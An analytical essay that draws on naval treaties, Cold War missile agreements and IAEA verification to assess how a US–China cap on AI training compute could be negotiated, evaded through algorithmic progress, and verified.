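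Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November. He explained this change of position by saying superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that same week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two positions are compatible if he wants a private bargain with Xi and no international body, but without inspectors, each side would have to rely on what it could see for itself.

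Washington also tightened its chip restrictions on 16 November, when the Commerce Department limited Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that renting chips this way would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders.

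| Step | What it involves | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Views on risks, and methods for testing models | Informs |
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious AI incidents | Informs |
| Military crisis-communications memorandum | Contact between the armed forces in a crisis | Informs, once signed |
| White House accord | Internal controls and auditors at American firms | Informs, if firms comply |
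| Human involvement in major operations | A restriction on military use | Would limit, but has no text or monitoring |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing defined yet | None so far |
| American rules on remote access to chips | Less compute for Chinese firms | Limits China without its consent |

None of the agreed steps limits the training of AI models in either country. Most are confidence-building measures, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Supporters hope such measures will lead to limits, but the hotline can hardly have caused the nuclear test ban that followed six weeks later. Negotiations on the ban had begun five years earlier, and both agreements were responses to the Cuban missile crisis.

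Even confidence-building has been slow. China announced the military memorandum after the September summit, but CBS News described its statement as light on details. American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and unsafe encounters at sea and in the air later that month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that disagreements within the American administration were holding up the memorandum. Trump and Xi were due to meet that month for the fourth time in 2026.

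### What would settle the question

If the United States and China signed a binding limit on both countries' AI while the United States was still half a year ahead, that would be strong evidence against the view that a leader agrees only when its lead has lost its value. An agreement to open another communication channel would not be, because the leader would give up almost nothing. If Chinese models caught up with American ones and the two governments still signed only agreements to talk, the lead could not be the main obstacle, and verification would be the more likely one.

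The other explanation is that leaders accept limits when they come to fear the technology itself. A serious accident would test this best if it harmed the United States but left its lead intact. If Washington then accepted limits on its own laboratories, fear of accidents would have led to restraint, as rivalry with an equal did in 1963. If it only tightened chip controls on China, the accident would have intensified the race.

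The guardrails may provide evidence sooner, if the two governments publish a text. The order of the steps will be more informative than the stated aims. The text would repeat Baruch's mistake if China had to open its data centres before the United States accepted any restriction, and Gromyko's if American laboratories had to stop before anyone could inspect Chinese ones. It would differ from both men's proposals if the two countries took small steps at the same time and each could see the other's.

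## Do limits hold when the race moves to what they leave out?

Even a limit that the United States and China both kept might not end the race between them. Negotiators have to limit something they can define and count, such as battleships, missile silos or the compute used in a training run, and each side can then spend its money on whatever the treaty leaves out. The treaty still slows the race if the substitute is weaker than the weapon it replaces.

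### Battleships, then cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that their taxpayers did not want to pay for. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap ships if the others did too. The United States would give up 13 large warships under construction and two already launched, saving hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the other two partly because it would have lost an open race. Isoroku Yamamoto, who later commanded Japan's fleet, called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties", according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*.

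The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5 to 5 to 3. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers also agreed, with a few exceptions, not to start any new capital ships until ten years after the conference opened.

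The treaty, a copy of which is in the National Library of New Zealand, defines a capital ship as a warship of more than 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches. It set no limit on the number of smaller ships, apart from aircraft carriers. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the United States had tried and failed to extend the ratio to them. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, and France accepted its small battleship allowance partly in return for freedom to build cruisers and submarines. The gap was therefore one of the concessions that secured the treaty, and negotiators who insisted on closing it might have reached no agreement at all.

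All five navies then built cruisers as large as the treaty allowed, with 8-inch guns. A conference in Geneva failed to limit them in 1927 because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and capped the tonnage of smaller warships. Its first article, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the building holiday through 1936. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits. Japan and the United States got around the new limits by putting fifteen 6-inch guns on large cruisers that counted as light ones. Japan designed its ships so that it could later fit 8-inch guns, which it did from 1939.

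The Washington treaty also encouraged navies to build aircraft carriers. It capped carrier tonnage well above what any navy then had, and it let each country convert two existing capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, according to a U.S. Navy history. The United States and Japan both did so. Twenty years later, carriers had replaced battleships as the most important warships.

Japan ended the system. Its naval leaders had come to see the ratio as a humiliation and demanded equality. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty without Japan, but they soon had to relax it. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

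The Washington treaty survived the building of cruisers, but failed when one party no longer wanted the balance it fixed. A cruiser cost much less than a battleship and could not fight one, so the navies ended up with less firepower than they had planned, even while they built around the limits.

### Multiple warheads and missile defence

SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, both wanted to save money, and both could count missile silos and submarines by satellite. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,710. The United States accepted the lower number because it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and because it led in fitting one missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target.

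Satellite images could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, so a limit on warheads would have needed closer inspection. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple warheads that the other was sure to refuse. The American version required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet version banned deployment but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

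The United States then put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles. That put about 6,600 warheads on fewer than 1,050 launchers, which the freeze allowed. The Soviet Union followed with up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles.

Missiles with multiple warheads made the nuclear balance less stable. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile has one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles for each one it destroys and comes out weaker. If every missile has ten, one missile can destroy five that carry fifty warheads in total. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Adding warheads to each missile was more dangerous than adding launchers would have been. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple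 warheads.

The ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on the same day as SALT I, limited missile defences to slow the race in offensive weapons. A country that wants 200 warheads to reach their targets needs 400 if the other side's defences stop half of them, and 800 if they stop three-quarters. The treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors across two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to 100 at one site. Neither side then needed extra warheads to be sure of getting through. The United States had justified its multiple warheads partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, but it kept deploying them after the treaty removed that reason. The treaty's effect is therefore hard to see in the warhead numbers of the 1970s, although they might have been higher without it.

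The negotiators also tried to cover weapons that did not exist yet. The treaty banned developing and testing missile defences based in space, in the air, at sea or on vehicles. In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for space-based defences, and his officials then claimed that the treaty allowed more testing than earlier administrations had thought. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk and admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

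The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002. Finke quotes President George W. Bush as saying that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. An offensive arms race did not follow immediately. The two countries had just agreed to cut their deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each, and American defences remained small, with 44 long-range interceptors by 2017.

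The effect may have come slowly. In 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater nuclear drone as answers to American missile defence. Neither weapon counted toward New START's limits. In May 2026 Russia and China said that President Trump's planned "Golden Dome" missile shield threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026).

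### Cutting warheads

Later treaties counted more and achieved real reductions.

| Treaty | Limits on each side | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft; all other countries |
| START I | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 counted warheads | Each side went from more than 10,000 counted warheads to fewer than 6,000 by 2001 | Warheads in storage; short-range weapons |
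| New START | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 counted warheads | Both sides met the limits by 2018 | Warheads in storage; short-range weapons; some new delivery systems |

Each superpower signed the INF Treaty to get rid of the other's missiles that it feared. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, and Soviet SS-20s threatened all of Western Europe. START I followed as the Cold War ended, when both governments had far more warheads than they could use. It limited missiles and bombers, warheads, and total missile payload at the same time, so neither side could easily offset a cut in one by expanding another. New START restored the inspections that had lapsed with START I. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real totals could be higher than the official ones.

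The INF Treaty ended over an accusation of cheating. In 2014 the United States said Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was building large numbers of missiles in the same range. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and 16 days later tested a type of missile the treaty had banned. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such weapons.

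New START broke down in stages. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. A month later Russia stopped sharing data on its nuclear forces, according to Isachenkov's *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023). Both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits. The treaty had already used its one permitted extension, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

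Trump said that others were "grossly" violating the treaty, but his officials objected mainly to what it left out. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, who pointed to Russia's short-range weapons and China's buildup. Both gaps are large. Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году* (2026), a Russian version of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' annual survey, put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads in March. Roughly 1,800 were on long-range missiles or at bomber bases, and the other 2,600 were short-range weapons or in storage. China's stockpile has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times. A treaty can therefore lose support because of its gaps even while the parties respect its limits.

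Putin offered to keep to the New START limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington never formally answered, according to Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. That morning, Trump said China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the two larger powers must make deep cuts first. Even so, no negotiations on limits were under way in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

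Lewis proposes that the three countries each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. By the latest figures, the United States has 659, Russia 540 and China about 492 (about 642 if it loads every launcher), so none of them would have to dismantle anything. Satellites could count them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests China might find this acceptable. But like SALT I, the pledge would cap launchers and not warheads. Lewis admits this limitation and values the plan mainly for the time it would give the countries to talk. Perry World House is more pessimistic and doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War's two-power model to three nuclear peers.

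### Algorithms under a compute cap

A cap on training compute would have a similar weakness, because it would leave out better algorithms, better data and the compute a model uses to answer questions. Finke notes that such a cap would not pause AI development even if it were set below the amounts developers commonly use.

Researchers measure hardware and algorithms together as effective compute, the compute that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the algorithms of some earlier year. If a treaty fixes physical compute at C and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, effective compute after t years is

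C × gᵗ.

It reaches ten times its starting level when gᵗ = 10, or after t = log 10 / log g years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Time until a fixed cap allows ten times the effective training | Growth in effective training over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 8-fold |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 32-fold |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 243-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 7,776-fold |

Nobody knows g precisely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI used more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, close to the threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time ran from five to 14 months, so a fixed cap could allow ten times the effective training after 1.4 to 3.9 years.

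Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of this progress depends on scale. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions on small models and added results from other research, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, which is less than about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of compute. If they are right, algorithms would improve more slowly for developers who could not scale up, and a cap would hold for longer.

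Other evidence suggests faster progress. These estimates leave out most of what developers do to a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that many such improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates also rely on data from before AI systems began doing AI research. So 3 is a reasonable central guess for g, though 1.5 or 6 would not be very surprising.

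Even a compute cap that leaves out algorithmic progress could slow the race considerably. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in training compute over 14 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. If better algorithms add another factor of three each year, effective compute without a cap grows 13.5-fold a year and increases tenfold in less than 11 months. With a fixed cap, the same increase takes 25 months.

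Algorithms are a better substitute for compute than cruisers were for battleships. Cruisers were weaker than battleships, and anyone could count them in harbour. A better algorithm can replace compute directly, can be copied with almost no effort, and may be small enough for a researcher to remember. A cap on compute would make such discoveries more valuable and give each side a reason to hide them, so the two governments could know less about each other's progress than they did before.

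Chinese laboratories provide some evidence of how developers respond to a shortage of compute. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. It also described several techniques for saving compute. But American laboratories with plenty of chips look for similar savings, so the shortage probably explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency.

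The end of a cap could also bring a sudden jump, as the end of the naval treaties did with the *Yamato*. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If effective compute tripled each year under an unchanged cap, developers would have 243 times the original amount when the agreement ended. If the parties then failed to agree and one country trained a model with ten times the permitted compute, its effective compute would be 2,430 times the level at the start of the treaty.

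### Limits that keep up

The parties could lower the cap as algorithms improved. Baker says a threshold should ideally change so that it always covers high-risk development. To hold effective compute steady against a threefold yearly gain, the parties would have to divide the cap by three every year. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and 16 H100 chips could do that much training in three days. By then the treaty would restrict much ordinary research, and inspectors would have to look for clusters far too small to find by satellite.

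A fixed schedule would also require the parties to guess g in advance. If they lowered the cap threefold a year and algorithms improved sixfold a year, effective compute would double every year and grow 32-fold in five years. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, effective compute would fall by 87 percent in five years, and developers would press their governments to leave the agreement.

Review conferences would let the parties correct such mistakes, but past reviews have been slow. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, and limiting cruisers took about that long. Nineteen years passed between SALT I and START I, the first treaty to cut the warheads that SALT I had left out. At a threefold yearly gain, an AI treaty would need a review at least every year, and whichever side gained from a looser limit could block a tighter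 one.

Automatic reductions that continued unless both sides agreed to stop them would deal with that problem. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting a two-thirds majority speed up the phase-out of a chemical for every member, including those that vote against it. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI.

The parties could also follow START I and limit several things at once. An AI treaty might cap the size of training runs, the size of clusters, the total stock of chips and the compute that developers spend on experiments. The last two limits could slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. If progress depends more on the ideas themselves than on experiments, the parties would need something like the restrictions on research in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which are much harder to enforce.

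Finke mentions restricting what AI systems can do instead, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. Better algorithms would not loosen such a limit. But nobody has yet defined these levels in a way that developers could not game, and inspectors could test a model only after it had been trained.

Independent testers could narrow the main uncertainty without waiting for a treaty. Each year they could take the best models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, score them on private tests, and estimate how much compute the previous year's methods would have needed to reach the same scores. They would have to exclude models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, because under a cap no much stronger models would exist to copy. If efficiency improved by about 1.5 times a year, a fixed cap reviewed every two or three years could work. If it improved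 by six times or more and the rate was still rising, governments could not renegotiate fast enough, and a treaty would have to limit chips and research as well.

The gap between American and Chinese models is another test of whether a compute cap would work. China's leading laboratories are now about seven months behind, with roughly a sixteenth of the compute. If they stayed that close as their access to chips tightened, without copying American models, it would show that algorithms easily replace compute and that a cap would not restrain anyone for long. If they fell steadily further behind, a cap would look much more effective.

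## How nuclear verification works and what it gives away

Broader limits usually need closer checks. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside, and an inspector sent to count warheads sees much else on the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this added exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Rivals could save much of that money by negotiating the settlement that their arms would otherwise have produced. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete, because a government could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect wherever it liked. Governments refuse because of the transparency-security trade-off: inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose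 secrets that an enemy can exploit. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

### The logic of the trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming in turn. An attempt to arm costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. A detects each attempt with probability τ, which is low if A has only its own spies and satellites and higher if B opens itself to monitoring. Under a deal, A gives B better terms for not arming and withdraws them if it catches B cheating. B keeps the deal if

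δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here δ is the discount factor, S is the value both sides save by avoiding conflict, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left side is the chance that A finds out times the reward B would then lose. The right side is B's expected gain from one attempt.

To take invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 100 in total, while conflict would leave A with 50 and B with 40, so S is 10. New weapons would be worth 70 to B, so G is 30. Let δ be 0.99, because each period is short, and let an attempt cost 1 and succeed 20 percent of the time. The inequality becomes 1.98 + 7.92τ ≥ 4.94, so A has to detect at least 37 percent of attempts. If A's spies and satellites can detect that many, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. If they detect only 20 percent, a deal requires B to allow inspections.

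Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would detect cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal. But this assumes that A can resume its own arming immediately. A government that had closed its laboratories under the deal might find that its scientists had left.

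When inspections do expose other secrets, they improve A's prospects in a conflict. In the example, once that information raises A's value from conflict above about 55, no settlement can both stop A from attacking and stop B from expelling the inspectors and arming. Suppose every extra 10 percentage points of detection shifts one unit of conflict value from B to A. A then has less to offer B, so it must detect at least 43 percent of attempts, but the deal becomes too dangerous if it detects more than 70 percent. If every 10 points shifts three units instead, A must detect at least 90 percent, but the deal becomes too dangerous at 37 percent, so no level of inspection can satisfy both sides.

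How bad the trade-off is depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what else they would see. A state makes nuclear material in a few large plants, but turning that material into a weapon is small-scale work that it can disguise as ordinary explosives testing on any of its military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran accordingly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman think routine access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack.

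### The evidence for it

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also guarded Saddam. The CIA had agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people planning a coup. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war. That seems too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and so had another reason to resist permanent monitoring.

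Between the world wars, governments limited battleships without inspection because spies and newspapers could follow their construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, since reservists looked like civilians and factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Allied inspectors had shown in Germany that close supervision could solve this problem, but Britain would not accept such supervision at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks had fallen so low that safety depended on other countries not finding out. If France had learned how weak Britain was, it would have had little reason to rely on the British promise to defend it.

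In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers, with inspectors to check the freeze. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves, and Moscow refused. By 1972 satellites could do enough of the checking for SALT I. The comparison supports the theory, but the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind.

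Other scholars give more weight to what governments want from a treaty. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes three aims that governments often pursue together: disarmament, stability and advantage. A government that wants an advantage may reject a limit that it could easily verify. Coe and Vaynman answer that such a government should still prefer a treaty that preserves its advantage cheaply. But the weaker side has to sign too, and it will not if it expects to catch up. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (2024) likewise puts the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all before that of how they would verify an agreement.

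Governments also have to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban negotiations. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off in a very large cavern. This was hard to do, but opponents of a full test ban argued that the mere possibility made the ban unverifiable. In the model, A's need for detection follows from the payoffs, but in Washington it also depended on which senators had to vote for the treaty.

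### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA's safeguards apply in full only to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers in the NPT offer selected facilities for inspection and can withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. The agency has therefore never had to prove to one nuclear power that another was disarming.

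A country has to declare its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. It must send preliminary plans for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the plans with the building during and after construction, looking for hidden rooms or pipes that could be used to divert material.

The operator then records everything that enters or leaves each area of the plant and, about once a year, measures what is there. Inspectors check the records, count and weigh containers, test some of them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. According to Baker, the seals carry identifying features that are hard to copy, which makes it hard to break one and replace it with a duplicate.

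The agency plans this work around the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built the factories and the rest of the weapon. The last column gives the traditional timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

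| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
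| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors can no longer account for 440 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium in Iran. It contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The table also shows a weakness in the goals, because a state that had made all its preparations could turn stolen plutonium into bomb parts in under a month, before a monthly inspection found the theft.

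Measurement error causes another problem. At the end of each accounting period, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 40 kilograms, extracts 800 and ships 790. It should have 50 left but finds 42, so 8 kilograms are missing, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent at such plants, which is also 8 kilograms here. A plant that diverted nothing would therefore show a loss at least this large in about one year out of six.

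If inspectors raised the alarm at every such loss, they would keep accusing honest operators. If they waited for a measured loss of 16 kilograms, which a plant with no theft would show only about 2 percent of the time, an operator who stole 8 kilograms would have an 84 percent chance of escaping notice. Inspectors could catch 95 percent of thefts with a 5 percent false alarm rate only if each theft were at least about 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs. Larger plants make detection harder. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to extract about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is 80 kilograms. The agency therefore also needs cameras, seals and inspectors who know the layout of the pipes.

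### What Iraq hid until 1991

Iraq hid its enrichment work from inspectors without needing to exploit measurement error. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. Iraq was learning to enrich uranium elsewhere on the same site and at other sites that it never declared. One of its methods used large electromagnets, a technique the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Western governments gave this technique little attention in their export controls because nobody expected a country to revive it.

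Governments designed the inspection system in 1970 and 1971 to confirm that declared material stayed where it belonged. West Germany and Japan, which had growing nuclear industries, worried that inspectors would pass commercial secrets to competitors in the nuclear-armed states, so the rules confined routine visits to agreed points inside declared plants. Inspectors had no routine right to look in other buildings. Governments reached an agreement despite the trade-off between transparency and security, but the trade-off left this large gap in it.

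After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash effort to extract weapons material from its safeguarded reactor fuel between inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted it. UN and IAEA inspectors then discovered the secret programme with the help of defectors, American intelligence, and search powers that only a defeated country would have accepted.

In 1993 the IAEA began a review called Programme 93+2. It separated the measures the agency could already take, such as swabbing surfaces in declared plants for traces of uranium, from those that needed new legal powers. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 set out the new powers. A country that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there.

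A longer declaration is useful even when it contains lies, because the government has more details to keep consistent. Baker gives the example of Syria, whose atomic agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite, supposedly for hospital radiation rooms, although the shipping papers described it as material for filtering acid. Syria stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed the unfinished Syrian reactor in 2007.

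Baker finds no known major failure in countries that have the protocol in force, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record is encouraging, but few attempts to cheat are known, and a successful one might still be undetected. The protocol is also voluntary. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, 45 countries with full safeguards agreements had no protocol in force in the early 2020s. The IAEA could say only that those countries' declared material was in peaceful use, while it was confident that 72 others had no secret material. Even determined inspectors often need a tip. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002.

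### How the superpowers checked each other

The United States and the Soviet Union first checked each other's weapons with their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which diplomats called "national technical means". In 1972 each promised not to interfere with the other's. Later treaties made satellites more useful by requiring a country to open the roofs over certain missiles on request. START I also banned most encryption of the data that missiles transmit during test flights, because each side used that data to work out how many warheads a missile could carry.

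Under the INF Treaty and START I, each side also gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors could expose a false entry in one visit, but they would struggle to disprove a false national total without visiting every base. Many missiles had serial numbers, so the inspected side could not easily move one missile between bases and show it twice.

Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base they wanted to see, and the host had nine hours to get them there. The inspectors also chose which missiles to examine, so a few visits could deter widespread cheating. If one missile in ten carried too many warheads, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and 20 checks would have an 88 percent chance.

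Factories were harder to verify. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed, and had also assembled the banned SS-20. The first stages of the two missiles looked almost the same. From July 1988, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Utah. Inspectors on both sides could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, measure its load and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the factory. The Americans remained at Votkinsk until START I expired in 2009. New START had no permanent monitors at factories, which Wasil and colleagues attribute to the expense and perhaps to greater trust.

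### Showing less

The arrangement at Votkinsk was a compromise. In the first INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own radar and stealth-aircraft plants. Some violations could have escaped notice under the final treaty, but Coe and Vaynman think it still provided enough assurance while giving away far fewer secrets. In terms of the earlier example, the agreed inspections shifted one unit of advantage instead of three.

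Managed access is a general name for such compromises. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, turn off screens and choose the inspectors' route, as long as it gives them a reasonable way to answer their question. Under START I, Russian and American crews covered the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Hosts also escorted inspectors everywhere and examined their instruments, while the inspectors tested those instruments against known samples to check that nobody had tampered with them.

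An information barrier lets an instrument take a sensitive measurement but show only a yes or no, for instance a green light if a sealed container holds more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium. INF inspectors used a simpler method for the same purpose, measuring neutrons outside a missile's canister. This was enough to tell one warhead from three but revealed little about how the warhead worked.

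Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it secretly records more than it shows, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light. One remedy is to build ten identical devices, let the inspector choose one for the measurement and let both sides take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one of the ten, there would be only a 10 percent chance that the inspector would choose it. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. Inspectors have never used such a device under a treaty to confirm that a warhead is real.

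Outside inspectors could in principle reduce the trade-off further by reporting only whether a country complied, but the penetration of the UN teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust them. Expelling inspectors does not undo what they have already seen. Daley adds that a host must also consider what an enemy might later learn by combining old inspection records with other data and better analytical methods.

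### How long it took

Some of these methods needed decades of technical work, while others were simple and waited for politics.

| Method | Start of work or first proposal | First use in a treaty system | Needed political change in Moscow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite counting | First successful American spy satellite, 1960 | 1972 | No |
| IAEA material accounting | Agency founded, 1957 | Early 1970s for the NPT | No |
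| Global network to detect nuclear tests | International expert group, 1976 | Treaty signed in 1996, still not in force | Partly |
| Missile inspections and factory monitoring | American demands for inspection from 1946 | 1988 | Yes |
| Additional Protocol | Review begun in 1993 | 1997 | No, but it followed the discovery in Iraq |
| Information barriers for warheads | Joint work from 1996 | None so far | Yes, for the work with Russia |

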